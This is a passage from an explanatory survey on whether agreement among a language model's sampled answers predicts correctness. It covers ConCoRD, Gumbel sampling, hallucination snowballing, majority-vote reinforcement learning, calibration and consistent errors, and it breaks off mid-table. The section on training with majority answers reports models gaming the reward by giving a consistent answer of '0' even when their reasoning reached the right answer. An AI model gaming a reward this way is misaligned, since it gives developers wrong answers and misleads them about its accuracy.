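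ConCoRD gives each combination of answers a score. An answer with probability *p* contributes a factor of p/(1 − p). If the classifier classifies two chosen answers as conflicting, ConCoRD multiplies the score by one minus the classifier's confidence in the conflict. A MaxSAT solver then searches for the combination with the highest score.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi both for the capital of Georgia and for the capital of Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 90% for Georgia, but 55% for Afghanistan, with Kabul at 45%, and the classifier is 90% sure that the two Tbilisi answers conflict. Using the odds of each answer, choosing Tbilisi twice scores 9 × 1.22 × 0.1 = 1.1, while Tbilisi and Kabul score 9 × 0.82 = 7.4, so the answer for Afghanistan changes to Kabul. If the model had been more confident in Tbilisi for Afghanistan than for Georgia,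 the same calculation could have removed the correct answer for Georgia. In practice, ConCoRD also weights the two models' contributions and ignores conflicts that the classifier is unsure about. The researchers tune both settings on separate questions.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. Both starting scores are higher than in the BeliefBank study, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable. When ConCoRD used the hand-filtered constraints instead of the classifier's, consistency was slightly higher, at 0.934, but F1 was only 0.862. The constraints are general rules with exceptions, and following them more closely made the answers less accurate. The gains were smaller on questions about pictures, where ConCoRD chose between a model's top two answers. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one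 model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another.

ConCoRD can also take in new information without retraining the model. A user adds a sentence that the solver must treat as true, and the solver favours answers that agree with it. One model's top answer for Australia's first capital was Canberra, but it changed to Melbourne when the researchers added a sentence about the country's early history. Adding sentences this way can update answers when facts change, though the average benefit was small. On a set of real search queries, adding a relevant sentence raised the largest model's score for overlap with the right answer from 0.332 to 0.351. Always picking the best of its four candidates would have given 0.423.

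### Reusing the randomness

Gumbel consistency sampling stores no answers at all. Introduced by de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, it makes replies to similar prompts more alike by reusing the random numbers behind them. It builds on a standard way to sample a token. For every token *i* in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks

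argmaxᵢ (log pᵢ + gᵢ)

where pᵢ is the token's probability. The shape of the Gumbel distribution ensures that each token wins with exactly its own probability. Ordinary sampling draws new numbers every time. If the program uses the same numbers for two prompts instead, and the prompts lead to the same probabilities, it will pick the same token for both. If the probabilities are *p* for one prompt and *q* for the other, the chance that both replies use token *k* is

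1 / (1 + Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pₖ, qᵢ/qₖ)), over every i other than k

Suppose the answers to Question A are single tokens, and a rewording lowers the right answer from 40% to 34% and raises each of the six wrong ones from 10% to 11%. Two independent samples, one for each wording, agree 20% of the time. If the two samples share random numbers, both give the right answer 34% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so they agree 94% of the time. Sharing the numbers doesn't change the model's accuracy, which is still 40% under the original wording and 34% under the new one.

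Longer replies are harder to align because the same word may come fifth in one reply and seventh in another. A second version of the method therefore reuses one list of random numbers throughout the reply. After each token, the program gives the chosen token a new number and rescales the others, so the next draw still follows the model's probabilities exactly.

The researchers tested this version on 300 questions and a rewording of each, using an embedding model to score how similar the replies were. At temperature 1, the average similarity rose from 72.0 to 80.9 for Mistral-7B, but only from 85.6 to 87.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already more consistent. Roughly halving the temperature would have produced the same gains. Greedy decoding gave the most similar replies, so the method is mainly useful for keeping the variety of a higher temperature.

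They did not measure whether the replies were true. The method can't change average accuracy, because each reply keeps its original probability. It is like storing the first answer permanently, since the model gives 1931 under nearly every wording with one set of random numbers and 1929 with another. The method also makes agreement worthless as evidence. If five independent samples give the same year, the model must assign that year a fairly high probability, but five replies that share their random numbers would probably agree even on a year with a probability of 10%.

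### Early mistakes that lead to more

A model also has a short-term store, because everything it has written in a conversation is part of its prompt. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that an early mistake can lead to others that the model would not otherwise make. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number, then supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately, it said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

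The researchers wrote 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline connections. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before giving any reasoning, and were right only 40% and 17% of the time. The researchers then asked each model, in new conversations, about the false claims in its own explanations. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Since "no" was always the right reply to these questions, a general tendency to say "no" could have raised the figures. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models' original mistake on the senator and airline questions was to say "yes".

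Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors, including all those about senators. But when GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, its reasoning contained a false claim of this kind about 95% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's past mistakes affect its later answers. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to update a running total with each new word. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the 100th step, even though the researchers scored each step by whether it correctly updated the previous total. Larger models didn't avoid the problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did, even when every earlier total was wrong.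 Removing the earlier steps from the prompt also helped. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models stayed accurate on a counter that only adds 1 each time, where they had failed on the running total.

Similar results come from long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim followed another in answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the small model. After an unsupported claim, the ratios imply about 50% and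 80%. So mistakes become rarer as models grow, but more concentrated. Later claims in a run of unsupported ones are also harder to catch by resampling, because their semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, was about 30% lower than that of the first.

A model may also stick to an answer simply because the prompt presents it as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final choice, sometimes after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. After advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it did not. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. When the prompt attributed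 the first choice to a different model, Gemma changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not it was visible.

In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't merely copying. A visible answer therefore has less influence when the model can easily check it than when it has to guess, as with an obscure date.

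For a running count, each sample must therefore come from a new conversation. If earlier answers are visible in the prompt, a new sample partly copies them, and the program is again counting its own replies.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

The methods above leave the model unchanged. A developer can make the effect permanent by training the model to give the answers that win its majority votes. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which needs questions but no answer key. For each question, the program draws 64 samples and finds the most common answer. It gives a reward of 1 to samples that match this answer and 0 to the rest, and a training algorithm makes the rewarded replies more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model.

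The gains in maths were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of AIME contest problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Five other models improved on GPQA, but by at most 4.9 points.

The modal ceiling applies only to a fixed model, so a model could score higher after training than the original model's majority vote. Training on one problem changes the model's answers to others, so later majority votes can produce better answers. In one experiment, single-sample and majority-vote accuracy both rose throughout training.

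For a single question taken alone, however, the reward only strengthens the answer that is already most common. Suppose each round of training doubles that answer's weight, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, right answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Question B, leading wrong answer | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
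| Question B, right answer | 30% | 19% | 11% | 6% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1, whether or not it is right. On Question B, training would make the model repeat a common wrong answer almost every time. A developer who then sampled more answers would find almost no sign that the model had ever given a different one.

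Training can also damage answers that were already right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that rewarding majority answers at first worked about as well as training with the true answers. Later, the models began to earn rewards by being consistent instead of correct, which can make accuracy collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps on science problems, a small Qwen model gave "0" as its final answer both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning contained the right answers, 68.4 grams and a formula for the wheel's speed. But every sample ended in 0, so all matched the majority and earned the full reward.

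Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early or controlling the order in which the model sees easy and hard problems. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey adds that such safeguards still depend on the model's own answers.

More samples and better statistics can't remove this dependence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in these rewards. A vote over a small set of samples may pick an answer that isn't the model's most common one, or the most common answer may be wrong. They find that the second problem generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the first. *Tool Verification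 for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with a tool before rewarding them, so a common wrong answer can lose the vote.

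## How well agreement predicts correctness

A developer can compute agreement (the share of samples that give the most common answer) without knowing the right answer, so it is a popular way to judge whether to trust a model. But it can mislead, as when the model's most common answer to Question B is wrong yet has 60% agreement, compared with 40% for its correct answer to Question A. Agreement is a useful signal only if, for most real questions, higher agreement goes with correct answers, and only tests can establish that.

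### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a developer asks a model six questions many times each, then checks the most common answers.

| Question | Agreement | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | right |
| 2 | 90% | wrong |
| 3 | 80% | right |
| 4 | 60% | wrong |
| 5 | 50% | right |
| 6 | 30% | wrong |

AUROC compares the agreement of every right answer with that of every wrong one. The table contains nine pairs, and the right answer has the higher agreement in six, so AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. A tied pair counts as half. Ties are common when there are few samples, because agreement among four samples can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) found that handling ties properly raised the AUROC of four-sample agreement from 0.870 to 0.919 on 50 maths problems.

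Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 to 1. For these six questions it is 0.29. When one of the two rankings contains only "right" and "wrong", ρ can't reach 1, and in a large set without ties in agreement it depends on AUROC:

ρ ≈ (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12p(1 − p))

where p is the share of right answers. Among n questions, right answers rank n(AUROC − 0.5) places above wrong ones on average. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the ranks (about n/√12) and multiplying by that of the right/wrong labels (√(p(1 − p))) gives ρ. If half the answers are right, a perfect ranking has a ρ of only 0.87, and a ρ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62.

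Agreement is calibrated if answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In the table, average agreement is 68% but only half of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between agreement and accuracy across bins of answers with similar agreement. With the top three questions in one bin and the bottom three in another, the gaps are 23 and 13 percentage points, so the error is 18 points.

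Good calibration and good ranking don't imply each other. Halving every agreement figure in the table would leave AUROC and ρ unchanged but alter the calibration. If a model had 50% agreement on every question and got half of them right, its agreement would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

If agreement is calibrated, its average equals the share of questions whose most common answer is right, so a developer could estimate the modal ceiling (the accuracy that voting approaches with many samples) without an answer key. With too few samples, however, average agreement is higher than the probability of the most common answer. Two samples on Question A match 22% of the time (100% agreement) and differ 78% of the time (50% agreement), so agreement averages 61%, although the most common answer has a probability of 40%. Lowering the temperature also raises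 agreement, even when the most common answer is wrong, as on Question B.

### Early evidence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced one of the first methods to use agreement for detecting hallucinations in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that a model that has learned about a subject will repeat the same facts, while invented facts will differ from sample to sample. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage on each of 238 subjects, mostly people, and then drew 20 more passages on each at temperature 1. In the most accurate version, ChatGPT judges whether each sample supports each sentence of the original passage. The sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it, so a sentence that 15 of 20 samples support scores 0.25.

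Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly wrong. When averaged over each passage, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation was still 0.76, while GPT-3's own token probabilities reached only 0.56. Comparing each passage with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article gave 0.86, so agreement provided much of the benefit of a reference text. These correlations are not comparable with those for single answers, because a passage rating can take many values between right and wrong. The task also favoured the method, because GPT-3 had made up many passages entirely, and those are easy to tell from mostly accurate ones.

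Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a different measure on a wider range of questions. This was Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy, which measures the spread of samples over groups with the same meaning:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), over every group c

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer in group *c*. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can take their place. For ten samples that match the shares on Question B (six, three and one), the entropy is

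−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

| Ten samples | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 0 |
| Question B: 6, 3 and 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Two answers, 5 each | 50% | 0.69 |
| Question A: 4, and six answers once each | 40% | 1.75 |
| All different | 10% | 2.30 |

Lower entropy means less uncertainty. Agreement depends only on the largest group, while entropy depends on all of them. This is why the even split has lower entropy than Question B despite its lower agreement. Both measures rank Question B above Question A, so both would favour the wrong answer.

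Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic. They drew ten samples per question and used their semantic entropy to predict whether a separate, low-temperature answer was right. The AUROC averaged 0.790 and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The comparison methods, which included the entropy of the exact wording, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, all scored about 0.69.

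They set out to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are arbitrary, scattered errors. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They state that the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. Their test counted every wrong answer, including systematic ones, so they regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Users can't know in advance which kind of error a model is making, so the figure for all errors is more relevant to them.

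*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. To measure calibration, the researchers asked four models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right.

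For all four models, answers given more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, the best calibrated, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. The larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than their smaller counterparts, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. When Wei and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, all of them consistently overstated it. The researchers grouped answers by matching text, which can count different wordings of one answer as separate answers and make a model look less consistent than it is.

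### Why agreement can match accuracy

A language model is calibrated if, for example, it agrees with itself 80% of the time when it is right 80% of the time. Training doesn't directly reward this, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it can still arise as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Suppose that on some group of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Training lowers the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true text). Leaving aside how the model divides its remaining probability, the loss is

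−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered its probability from 70% to 60%, the loss would fall to −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673. Training should make such easy improvements, and when none are left, agreement matches accuracy.

The improvement is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It needs this estimate because making "Paris" less likely as its final answer means adjusting its probabilities from the first token on. A model can plausibly make such an estimate for the capital of France, but this is much less plausible for a maths problem that it solves in writing, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't produced yet. The argument also covers only training to predict text. The later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, which uses rewards or human preferences, minimises a different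 quantity and gives no reason to expect calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of this argument, that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The other steps rest on weaker proofs and on experiments. In more than 650 tests, the researchers drew 50 samples per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many chat versions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the original model and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a version also trained on human preferences.

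Written reasoning made agreement a less calibrated measure of accuracy in maths, and agreement sometimes understated accuracy. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

These results limit what a developer can assume, because most people use chat versions and many of the strongest models reason before they answer. But neither feature always spoils calibration, since o1-preview has both and is well calibrated.

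### A large test on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured the link between agreement and correctness in 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected the samples for an assignment. Each compared two models or two prompts on the same questions, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

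The table shows average agreement, the share of questions on which the most common answer was right, and the rank correlation between the two. Each pair of rows is one comparison, with its own students and questions.

| Model | GPQA: agreement | Right | ρ | AIME: agreement | Right | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 39% | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 51% | 0.30 | 51% | 32% | 0.59 |
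| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 52% | 0.26 | 58% | 36% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 61% | 44% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

All twelve correlations are positive and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They range from 0.20 to 0.59, which by the formula above corresponds to AUROCs of at most about 0.62 and 0.87. Ties would lower both figures. Agreement was more informative on AIME than on GPQA in every row. One likely reason is that wrong answers are less likely to match on AIME, where each problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, than on GPQA, where each question has three.

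The largest model had the least informative agreement. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than mini did but was right slightly less often. Its agreement reached 80% on 77% of the entries (one student's 50 samples for one question), and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Keeping only these answers would have raised accuracy from 48% to just 52%. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them.

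Step-by-step reasoning made mini more accurate. The share of GPQA questions on which its most common answer was right rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%. The effect on the correlation between agreement and correctness was less certain. On GPQA the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the confidence interval for the change (−0.03 to 0.27) includes zero, and on AIME the correlation hardly changed.

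Some of the agreement on GPQA seems to come from the position of the options instead of their content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions in two ways and ran the two larger models again. Mini's most common answer had the same content across the orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A model that tends to choose certain letters can repeat the same letter without consistently favouring the content of that option.

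The student-run data has other weaknesses: the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. With an ordinary prompt, mini's accuracy on AIME was 24%, 32% or 36% depending on the comparison, which shows how much such details and the choice of questions can matter. Ding therefore repeated part of the test on 48 GPQA questions with a fixed prompt and recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (89% against 82%), and both were right on 48% of the questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, too small a difference to be reliable with so few questions. The finding that GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence that its agreement predicted correctness less well than mini's comes mainly from the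 students' runs.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. Ding ran a smaller check on three newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 got only 20% of its high-agreement answers wrong. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus, 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.29 for the small Haiku 4.5.

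This resembles the pattern in the GPT-4.1 family, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals for Opus (0.19 to 0.67) and Sonnet (0.54 to 0.90) overlap, and Sonnet's lead in accuracy, 63% to 58%, is about two questions. Ding also could not control the temperature or stop the models from reasoning internally.

Strong models make few mistakes on older benchmarks, so researchers have few errors with which to test whether agreement predicts correctness. Sethi drew three samples from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for each of 60 grade-school maths problems and compared them with its greedy answer. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, but the confidence interval ran from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). The model made only four errors, and the samples disagreed with its greedy answer on only two problems.

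When GPT-6.2 Astra got a question wrong in Kelly and colleagues' tests, it was usually wrong on every sample, so repeated sampling may detect few of the strongest models' errors. But the wrong answers may have differed between samples, so agreement could still have been low on some questions.

### Scientific questions and relational facts

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven sets of science and maths questions, including GPQA. They took ten samples per prompt and compared agreement on the final answer with three other signals of confidence. Only agreement was well calibrated. When asked to state their confidence, the models mostly gave one of a few high numbers, regardless of accuracy. The probability they assigned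 to their own answer being true was usually close to 100%. The third signal, the product of the confidence scores for all the tokens, was near zero for every long answer.

This seems to contradict Ding's result on GPQA, but the two studies measured different things. Müller and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, asked them to reason about whether it was correct, and measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the same yes-or-no judgement. This removes most of the effect of an option's position. It also makes it easier for accuracy to match high agreement. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time.

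One of Müller and colleagues' main summary scores is easier to satisfy than calibration. It measures whether accuracy rises with agreement, which can happen even if answers with 80% agreement are right only 60% of the time. This may partly explain why they found good calibration in chat and reasoning models, where Nakkiran and colleagues often found it poor. Müller and colleagues list three conditions that can make agreement unreliable: a model may repeat the same wrong answer, a question may have several valid readings, or the program may group the answers badly.

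In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested agreement across rewordings of simple facts instead of across repeated samples. They wrote each of 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, in five ways, with a fixed list of possible answers. For each wording, they took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

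Simple agreement did poorly on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Agreement scored 0.110 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.153 for Qwen3.5-9B. For the much weaker OPT-350M it scored 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

Agreement predicted correctness better when the researchers combined it with the model's probabilities. Suppose a model picks Afghanistan under four wordings, with probabilities of 50%, 60%, 40% and 50%, and Iran under the fifth. Agreement is 80%. The combined score adds up the four probabilities for Afghanistan and divides by five, giving 40%. This lowered the Brier scores of the three models to 0.076, 0.095 and 0.127. Simple agreement ignores how strongly the model prefers an answer, so it can be 100% even when the model only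 slightly prefers that answer each time. The method requires the model's probabilities and a list of candidate answers, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have.

### Questions with several right answers

When a question has several correct answers, agreement can be low even if the model is neither unsure nor wrong. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 samples, 12 name ibuprofen, 6 name acetaminophen and 2 are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but an answer of "acetaminophen" matches only 30% of the samples. If the user asks instead for the active ingredient in Tylenol, which has one right answer, the same model might give acetaminophen 18 times out of 20, for 90% agreement.

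If the two wrong samples name the same drug, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as on Question B. Only the 10% answer is wrong here, whereas the 60% answer is also wrong on Question B. The two questions still have the same agreement and the same semantic entropy, and any other score based only on the shares will also be the same for both.

The researchers measured the effect with 12,000 questions that have one, two, four or six right answers, such as a request to name one person who received a given award between two given years. Widening the range of years allows more right answers without changing the wording. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

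| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Agreement fell even though the questions became easier. It fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the bigger drop to the larger model's wider knowledge, since a model that knows six prizewinners can spread its answers over all six.

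Agreement predicts correctness less well when the questions in a set have different numbers of right answers. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions with one right answer and 0.75 on a mix of all four kinds of question. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.79 to 0.73. In both cases, right answers to the open questions had low agreement, so they looked like wrong answers to the other questions.

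A developer can avoid part of the problem by asking narrower questions. SimpleQA, for example, replaced "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" with versions that ask for the city or the company. For questions that have to stay open, Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the model's sampled answers. The total is high if a few answers hold most of the probability, even if they differ, and low if the probability is spread over many unlikely answers. On the mixed questions, the method raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. It also can't separate the headache question from Question B, because in both cases a few answers hold nearly all of the probability.

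## When the consistent answer is wrong

When a question has several right answers, a model can look unsure even though it is right. It is more dangerous for every sample to give the same false answer, because agreement is then 100%, semantic entropy is zero, and a vote always returns that answer.

### Consistent errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that all 15 samples repeated at temperature 0.5, in nine chat models. Five were from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. As the models grew, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, while the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

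Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain, but they may occur on different questions in different models. A larger model may correct some of a smaller one's consistent errors and repeat a single wrong answer to other questions where the smaller one's answers varied. Totals can't show whether this happens.

The number of samples that agree also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives a one-word wrong answer with 90% probability and one other answer with 10%. All 15 samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples would give it 83% of the time.

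Newer and stronger models also make many consistent errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 finance questions from each of four sets. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing or translating, and made three versions of each alteration. For each question and type of alteration, they scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers to the original and the three versions agreed, which gave 23,170 results.

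| Consistency | Results | Wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 5.8% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 33.7% | 40% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. But the models were consistent on 90% of the results, so consistent answers still accounted for most of the errors. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

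### Why detectors miss them

Suppose every wrong answer in a test has a semantic entropy of zero. No right answer can have lower entropy, so each can at best tie with the wrong ones, and a tie counts as half a win in AUROC. AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5, and it drops below that if any right answers have entropy above zero, because those look less certain than the wrong ones. If 80% of the right answers have zero entropy, for example, AUROC is 0.8/2 = 0.4.

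Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only consistent errors and one with only scattered errors. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and the two sources of questions.

| Detector | Scattered errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
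| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy's individual scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on scattered errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. This failure follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. Even the probe did much worse on consistent errors, so these errors also look more like right answers inside the model.

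AUROC on a mixture of scattered and consistent errors is the weighted average of the scores on each type, provided the right answers stay the same. Semantic entropy scores about 0.81 if one error in six is consistent, and 0.67 if half are. A detector that works well on a small model may therefore work less well on a larger one whose scattered errors have mostly disappeared.

The last row of the table is Tan and colleagues' remedy, the cross-model probe. The program passes the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which processes them once without writing a reply. A small classifier reads the second model's activations and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The program then combines this estimate, s₂, with the one from the first model's probe, s₁:

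score = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

The researchers chose the weight λ using separate validation questions. Larger second models helped more. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe detected its consistent errors in SciQ with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama-3.2-3B raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model's activations no weight. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a better model. The method also needs labelled answers for training and access to the internals of both models, and it flags errors without correcting them.

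The cross-model probe works best if different models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. But this result comes from a single pair of models, and Llama is much larger, so it probably makes fewer errors of any kind.

Zhang and colleagues found more overlap between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared test items, 3.5 times the roughly 45 the researchers calculated for independent errors. That ratio may be too low, because the 45 appears to include shared errors of every kind, and the models had 282 of those. Some overlap is inevitable, though, when certain questions are hard for every model. Checking answers against a second model can therefore reveal some consistent errors, but agreement between the models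 is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Voting moves accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. Utkarsh Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measures this effect on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models at temperature 0.7, and compared a vote over all 64 samples with a single sample.

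| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
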